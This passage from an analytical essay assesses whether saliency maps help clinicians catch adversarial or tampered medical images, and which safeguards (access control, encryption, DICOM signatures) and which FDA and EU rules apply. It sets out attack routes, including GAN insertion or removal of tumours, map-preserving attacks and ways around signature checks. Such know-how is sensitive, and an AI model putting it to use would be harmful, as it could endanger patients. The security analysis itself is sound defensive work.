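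Participants assessed two of the cases without any model output, and their accuracy on these, 73.0%, was the baseline. Six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray behind each prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

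| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points). The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

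The test was fairly favourable to the maps because, as Malcom and Smith explain, the maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The maps had therefore exposed the problem, and the failure came afterwards. Sarah Jabbour's own explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Participants may also have had little reason to be alarmed by a map that highlighted the ribs, because saliency maps often miss the disease even when the diagnosis is right.

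In other respects, the test was harder than it would be in a radiology department. The participants were not radiologists, and they answered an online survey with no real patient at risk. A specialist with more time might do better, but an attacker who kept the map on the lungs would remove even the clue that these participants had.

### Overruling a model that seems to know

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a randomised study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then received advice from what they believed was a diagnostic model. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

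Physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they did so in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without checking.

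Three radiologists on the research team drew the boxes to imitate those of a good model. The cases with wrong advice therefore roughly resemble an attack that forges both the diagnosis and the map, since the physicians saw a false finding with a tidy box beside it. However, every physician received some explanation, so the study cannot show whether boxes are worse than no explanation. It also does not report how many of these cases the physicians would have diagnosed correctly without advice.

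Radiologists rated correct advice as clearly more useful than wrong advice, while the gap was much smaller among the other physicians. This suggests that radiologists may notice when some advice is poor, though they may still follow it.

Even specialists find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion from an AI system they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An attacker would benefit from the same trust, because users of a model that has been right for months have little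 reason to doubt its output on one altered scan.

Experience with a particular product may not help much either. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, radiologists described learning where their chest X-ray tool tends to go wrong and checking those findings more carefully. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but an attacker can cause errors where the tool is normally reliable, and these radiologists would check those findings least carefully.

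In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 participants, mostly physicians with some medical students, saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each of eight kinds of explanation. Half the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants found them harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation. The most popular format, a box with a written report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Each format was tested with only one incorrect diagnosis, so the ranking may depend as much on which X-rays were difficult as on the explanations.

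### Studies in which explanations helped

Some of the evidence is more favourable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the model's explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only its output. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 8 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real.

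Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, which suggests that the gain came from fewer false alarms. If the balanced accuracy was calculated from that figure, the share of healthy X-rays wrongly called diseased fell from about 32% to 23%. Explanations like these might therefore help a radiologist reject a lesion that isn't there. There is less reason to expect them to help when an attack hides a real lesion, because the map for a negative result has no lesion to highlight.

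In another experiment, explanations added almost no benefit beyond that of the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. It was one of only eight studies that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not significant, and it might reflect another look at the scan, since the surgeons saw the three conditions in that order.

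Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch a wrong output seems to depend partly on what it lets them check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, found that one type of explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions but gave them no way to check how the model had combined those lesions into a stage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, but it also links reassuring explanations to over-reliance.

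The effect of written explanations also depends on their format. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists used explanations from large language models. Their diagnostic performance was best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors know that format well.

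### Radiologists looking for manipulated mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to make deceptive mammograms by inserting cancerous tissue into healthy images and removing it from cancerous ones. This kind of system pairs a network that makes images with one that is trained to tell them from real ones. A diagnostic model misclassified the altered images in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. It misclassified 42 of 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of 319 with cancer inserted.

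Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them. They then took a second test on 440 new images. "Doubted" in the table means that the radiologist called a real image fake or was unsure.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images spotted, before | Real images doubted, before | Altered images spotted, after | Real images doubted, after |
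|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Reader 5 could barely tell real images from altered ones in the first test and did worse than chance in the second. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no drawback. I read the results less favourably. Reader 2 spotted more altered images after the training but also doubted more real ones, by about the same amount, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious of all images rather than better at telling them apart. Only Reader 3 clearly improved, from 67% to 75% correct overall.

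The radiologists had been asked to look for fakes, and half the images were fake. Someone reading routine scans would be less alert, so these figures probably overstate how often a clinician would notice a fake. But the radiologists did not have the patient's earlier scans or notes, which might have shown that a tumour had suddenly disappeared.

Unlike the adversarial examples discussed so far, these images can lack the evidence of disease, because a generator can remove a tumour. The model's answer is then wrong for the patient even though it may match the image, and a radiologist who reads the same image can make the same mistake. An invisible perturbation leaves the tumour in the image, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the model's answer contradicts what the image shows.

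That is a reasonable argument for having a radiologist read the image, preferably before seeing the model's answer. It doesn't support using a saliency map, since the radiologist would catch the error without one. It also depends on the radiologist being willing to disagree with the model, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues puts in doubt. And the disease must be clear enough to see, which it would not be in the borderline cases that a dishonest doctor might choose.

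Zhou and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise manipulated images, but did not show them saliency maps or ask them for a diagnosis. Their results therefore don't show whether an explanation helps readers recognise manipulation. A direct test would record radiologists' final diagnoses on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with and without maps, and would include some attacks that preserve the map.

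### Individual patients and audits

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a broader case against relying on explanations for individual decisions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Supporters hope that explanations will build clinicians' trust, show how a model reaches its decisions and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods are unlikely to do this for a particular patient, because they fail in ways that can mislead the person making the decision. The researchers recommend rigorous testing on data from inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

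A related objection is that an explanation added afterwards can make people feel they understand a model when they do not. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". The original model still makes the decision, and the explanation only describes it. The quick agreement that Prinster and colleagues observed is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it.

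The studies of biased and mistaken models mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues, but the validation they propose instead of explanations does not deal with attacks either. A model that performs well in attack-free tests at ten hospitals can still misclassify every image under PGD. Validation would have to include adaptive attacks to show how secure a model is.

In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about what explanations could become. They argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and its users, not a property of the model, so developers need to design explanations with clinicians and test them on clinicians. On this view, the poor results for heat maps are evidence against that format, and other formats could work better. The differences between formats give this view some support. But a format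 that helps with ordinary errors would still need testing against someone trying to exploit it.

Another reply is that maps are useful to developers even if they don't help with individual patients. The standard example is the chest X-ray model that relied on left and right markers. Unlike clinicians, developers auditing a model can look at many maps at once, take their time and test a suspicion with an experiment.

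A model's reliance on a marker is much easier to detect from many maps than from one. Suppose a sound model's map highlights the corner of the image 10% of the time by accident, and the map of a model that relies on the marker there does so 40% of the time. A clinician can conclude little from one highlighted corner. In 50 maps, a developer would expect about 5 highlighted corners from the sound model and 20 from the other. A rule that rejects any model with 12 or more would be wrong less than 1% of the time for either model. The developer can then cover the markers and see whether the diagnoses change, a test that works even if the maps are unfaithful.

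Ghassemi and colleagues criticise the use of explanations in decisions about individual patients, which is compatible with using them to audit a model. A dishonest developer can train a model so that its explanation maps do not show a shortcut it relies on, so an audit works best when the auditors control the training or can run further tests themselves.

Hospitals could also monitor maps while a model is in use. Chapagai and colleagues found that the DenseNet's highlighting became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The vision transformer's highlighting became more concentrated there for some findings, so a change in highlighting alone did not show whether the diagnoses had become less reliable. Such a change would still give a hospital a reason to check the model against cases with a known diagnosis. However, a few attacked X-rays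 among thousands would hardly affect the average concentration.

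## Whether hospitals face this attack, and safeguards outside the model

Whether the two defences are worth the lost accuracy and false alarms depends on how likely an attack is and whether a safeguard with fewer drawbacks would stop it.

### Access and motive

Medical images are often poorly protected. *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of tampering with CT scans, reports that a quick internet search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed online. A researcher at the security company McAfee had shown that an intruder could use such web portals to view and change a patient's scan. The paper partly blames hospital security policies, which mostly control who can see the data and do less to check whether anyone has changed them. Levy and colleagues write that more than 500 healthcare organisations reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people.

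These figures mostly describe places where outsiders could read data. None measures how often an attacker could also feed the model an altered image.

Finlayson and colleagues based their case on fraud in billing, insurance and drug trials. Levy and colleagues describe further motives. A patient might add a lesion to a brain scan to support an insurance claim, or make a fracture look slightly larger to get treatment sooner. A criminal might alter an unknown number of scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Not all of these attacks need an adversarial example, though. A lesion must be visible to convince a doctor, and the ransom scheme would work with any kind of tampering.

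### Simpler ways to do harm

The main objection is that someone who can alter images in an archive has easier ways to do damage. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Attackers can lock a hospital's files this way without knowing anything about its diagnostic models.

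An attacker who wants to change a particular diagnosis can alter what the doctor sees. *CT-GAN* describes a network that adds or removes signs of disease in a scan before the radiologist reads it, which misleads both the radiologist and the doctor who receives the report. When a person reads the scan, changing the visible signs of disease is probably more reliable than using an ordinary adversarial example, and adversarial training cannot restore a tumour that someone has erased. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of similar tampering with X-rays and retinal photographs, goes further and argues that ordinary adversarial examples are ineffective when a professional examines the image. That is too strong, because radiologists in several experiments followed wrong advice from a model even though the image was genuine.

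An attacker has most reason to make an invisible change when the model's output takes effect before anyone reads the image. Examples include automated screening, an insurer's check before it pays for surgery, and software that decides which scans a radiologist reads first. An invisible change also helps the attacker avoid blame, because the image appears normal if an investigator later looks at it, and the wrong diagnosis looks like the model's own mistake.

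The money may also be better spent on ordinary faults. Motion blur, for example, can badly reduce a model's accuracy without an attack. For tissue slides, only mass sabotage, not occasional fraud, would reach the break-even rate of about 18%. This is a good argument against accepting a large loss of accuracy, but a weaker one against safeguards that don't reduce accuracy.

### What is known about real attacks

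Finlayson and his co-authors wrote in 2019 that nobody had discovered an adversarial attack in health care, but their statement is too old to show whether one has happened since.

Recent papers still base their warnings on what an attacker could do. In August 2026, Pal and colleagues wrote that a realistic attack "could theoretically" suppress disease detection or produce false alerts. The attacker would have to alter images before they reached the model, compromise the software that processes them, or change data moving between systems. Pal and colleagues expect the threat to become more relevant as hospitals connect models to archives, triage systems and cloud services. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska call radiology "a prime target for cyberattacks", but they support their warning about adversarial attacks with drops in accuracy, such as a fall from 87% to below 12% for brain tumours.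 These drops indicate how much damage an attack could do but don't measure how often anyone attempts one.

A real attack could easily go unnoticed. The altered image would look normal, and staff would have little reason to think the wrong output was more than an ordinary model error. They would usually need the original image, or a record of what it contained, to prove tampering. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are not happening, and it is no evidence that they are common. Any attack rate a hospital uses to choose between defences is therefore a guess.

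### Access control and encrypted transfer

A hospital's images usually come from its own scanners and travel over its own network. This gives hospitals an advantage over many other users of image models, such as those doing face recognition, where the attacker often supplies the image. Levy and colleagues therefore advise administrators to put more effort into securing the hospital network than into detecting adversarial examples.

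Access control limits which people and programs may read or change an image. The FDA guidance recommends giving each only the access its task requires. A diagnostic model, for example, needs to read scans and record its findings, but not overwrite the scans. With its access restricted in this way, an intruder who took over the model's software could not use it to alter archived scans. The guidance also suggests stronger login checks for administrators and service technicians, such as a password plus a second proof of identity.

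Encrypted transfer protects images as they move between machines. A well-designed connection also checks the identity of both machines and detects changes made in transit. This protection ends when the image arrives, so an intruder inside the archive can alter the decrypted copy. A simple checksum catches accidental transmission errors, but it cannot be relied on to detect tampering, because an attacker who changes the image can calculate a new checksum to match.

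Hardening the network doesn't keep out every attacker, because employees need access to the images to do their jobs and some of them may be dishonest. Levy and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that hardening will leave attackers unable to access the images.

### How a digital signature works

DICOM, the standard format for storing and exchanging medical images, includes a place for digital signatures. A signature lets the receiver check that the pixels have not changed since someone signed them. It relies on a hash, which is a short code computed from the image, and on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key.

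1. The scanner creates an image and computes the hash of its pixels.
2. It encrypts the hash with its private key and stores the result, the signature, in the image file. A certificate identifies the owner of the matching public key.
3. The file travels through the network and the archive.
4. Before running the model, the diagnostic software computes the hash of the pixels it has received.
5. It decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two hashes. If they match, it runs the model. If they differ, it holds the image back and alerts staff.

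RSA, the method that DICOM's signature profiles use, does this with remainders after division. Leaving out some technical padding, a hash $h$ gives the signature $s$, and the receiver recovers $h$ from $s$:

$$s=h^{d}\bmod n,\qquad h=s^{e}\bmod n .$$

The number $d$ is the private key, and $e$ and $n$ form the public key. Suppose an image has three pixels, with values 120, 130 and 150, and the hash is the remainder when their sum is divided by 33. The sum is 400, so the hash is 4. With $n=33$, $d=7$ and $e=3$, the signature is $4^7 \bmod 33=16$. The receiver computes $16^3 \bmod 33=4$, which matches the hash.

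If an attacker raises the second pixel by 4 levels, the sum becomes 404 and the hash becomes 8. The signature still decrypts to 4, so the check fails. To pass it, the attacker would need a signature that decrypts to 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find one by trial and error. A typical real key has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature with today's computers without the private key.

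The hash in this example is also weak, because raising one pixel by 4 and lowering another by 4 leaves it unchanged. Real hash functions make it impractical to find another image with the same hash. However, DICOM (2026) still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions for which researchers have constructed different files with the same hash. Hospitals can avoid this weakness by choosing the newer SHA-2 functions, which the standard also permits.

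The DICOM standard (2024) provides for digital signatures at different stages. A creator signature shows that the pixels have not changed since the image was created. An authorisation signature shows that they are the same pixels a technician or physician saw when approving the image for use.

Unlike adversarial training, a signature has no perturbation budget, so it reveals a change of one grey level in one pixel as readily as the removal of a tumour. Knowing the model's parameters does not help the attacker, and an unusual disease does not cause a false alarm. But legitimate processing, such as compressing, resizing or brightening an image, can also change the pixel values and break the signature. Any program that does this has to check the old signature and sign the new version, which gives the hospital another private key to protect.

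### What a signature cannot show

The table assumes that the scanner signs each image when it creates it.

| What the attacker does | Does the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Changes the image in the archive or in transit | Yes, if the receiving software checks |
| Changes the image and deletes the signature | Only if the hospital refuses unsigned images |
| Changes the image before the scanner signs it | No |
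| Takes over the scanner or copies its private key | No, because the altered images have valid signatures |
| Changes pixel values inside the diagnostic software after the check | No |
| Replaces or retrains the model | No, because the signature covers only the image |

A signature on the file would therefore probably not reveal the attacks Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested with budgets below half a grey level.

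Photographs that patients take at home are another gap. A clinic can sign a photograph when it arrives, but the signature shows only that nobody changed it afterwards. The photograph can still be false, blurred or of the wrong patient. The FDA guidance makes the general point that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not their validity.

Whether a digital signature would stop the dishonest doctor in Finlayson and colleagues' examples depends on who signs the image and who checks it. If an insurer accepted only images signed by a registered scanner, a doctor could no longer just edit the file before submitting a claim. A doctor who controlled the scanner might still get it to sign an altered image. Skin photographs would be harder to protect because they may come from an ordinary camera with no trusted signature. Levy and colleagues say that signatures can "provably guarantee"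 that nobody has tampered with an image, but this covers only tampering after signing, and only while the private key stays secret.

### How widely hospitals use signatures

DICOM does not require equipment to add a creator signature, but systems that claim to follow its basic signature profile must check signatures "wherever possible" (DICOM, 2026). Levy and colleagues report that some scanners can create signatures.

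An expert interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says that hospitals cannot use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers have not built them in. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM Is Poorly Accepted* attributes the low use of secure DICOM partly to fears that it will delay access to images and disrupt workflows. MedCrypt is a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Use appears to be low, but neither source gives a figure for how many hospitals sign images or check signatures.

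Signatures protect a hospital less if some of its scanners cannot sign images, because the diagnostic software must then accept unsigned ones, and an attacker can delete the signature from an altered file. The expert in *Diagnostic Imaging* recommends that receiving systems warn users when a signature is missing or fails the check. A hospital could also keep a list of the scanners that sign and block any unsigned image labelled as coming from one of them.

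### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, advises manufacturers to verify the integrity of all incoming data. Signatures on images could help them do this. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of certain connected devices to have procedures that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

The FDA's list of recommended tests includes malformed inputs, known software vulnerabilities and fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of random or corrupted inputs to make it fail. Adversarial examples and adaptive attacks are not named on the list, although the FDA presents it as incomplete. Fuzz testing is a poor substitute for testing against them, because a model could pass many random tests and still fail against an adversarial attack such as PGD.

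The guidance also recommends penetration testing, which is closer to an adaptive attack because the testers study the actual product and try to exploit its weaknesses. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also show through testing that their safeguards work against the threats they have identified. A manufacturer that listed adversarial examples among those threats would have a reason to attack its own model. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to a 2025 document, AAMI CR515, that helps manufacturers identify threats to machine-learning devices.

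The guidance recommends less documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, which it says could include a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity as they were. An update that retrains a diagnostic model might fit that description and so escape close attention, even though retraining can greatly change the model's robust accuracy.

In a separate draft on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of connected devices to address seven risks, including model evasion, which covers adversarial examples, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre plans to issue a final version. A guide by the security company Blue Goat Cyber, reviewed in October 2026, still describes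 the document as a draft whose proposals are not current requirements.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about the threat. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls adversarial examples. These requirements cover AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body.

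The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties by a year, so they now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted the requirements for medical technology applied entirely through existing device law, but lawmakers kept medical technology under the AI Act. The European Commission may still limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

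Models already on the market by that date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model sold to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 15. The 2030 deadline may also apply to models in public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

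Article 15 does not specify which attacks a manufacturer must use in testing. A company might cite a detector that catches 95% of standard attacks without having tested it against an attack designed to evade it. Technical standards could require such adaptive attacks, but delays in preparing standards are one reason stated in the amending regulation for postponing the duties. Pal and colleagues suggest that evaluations should also include attacks made with image generators.
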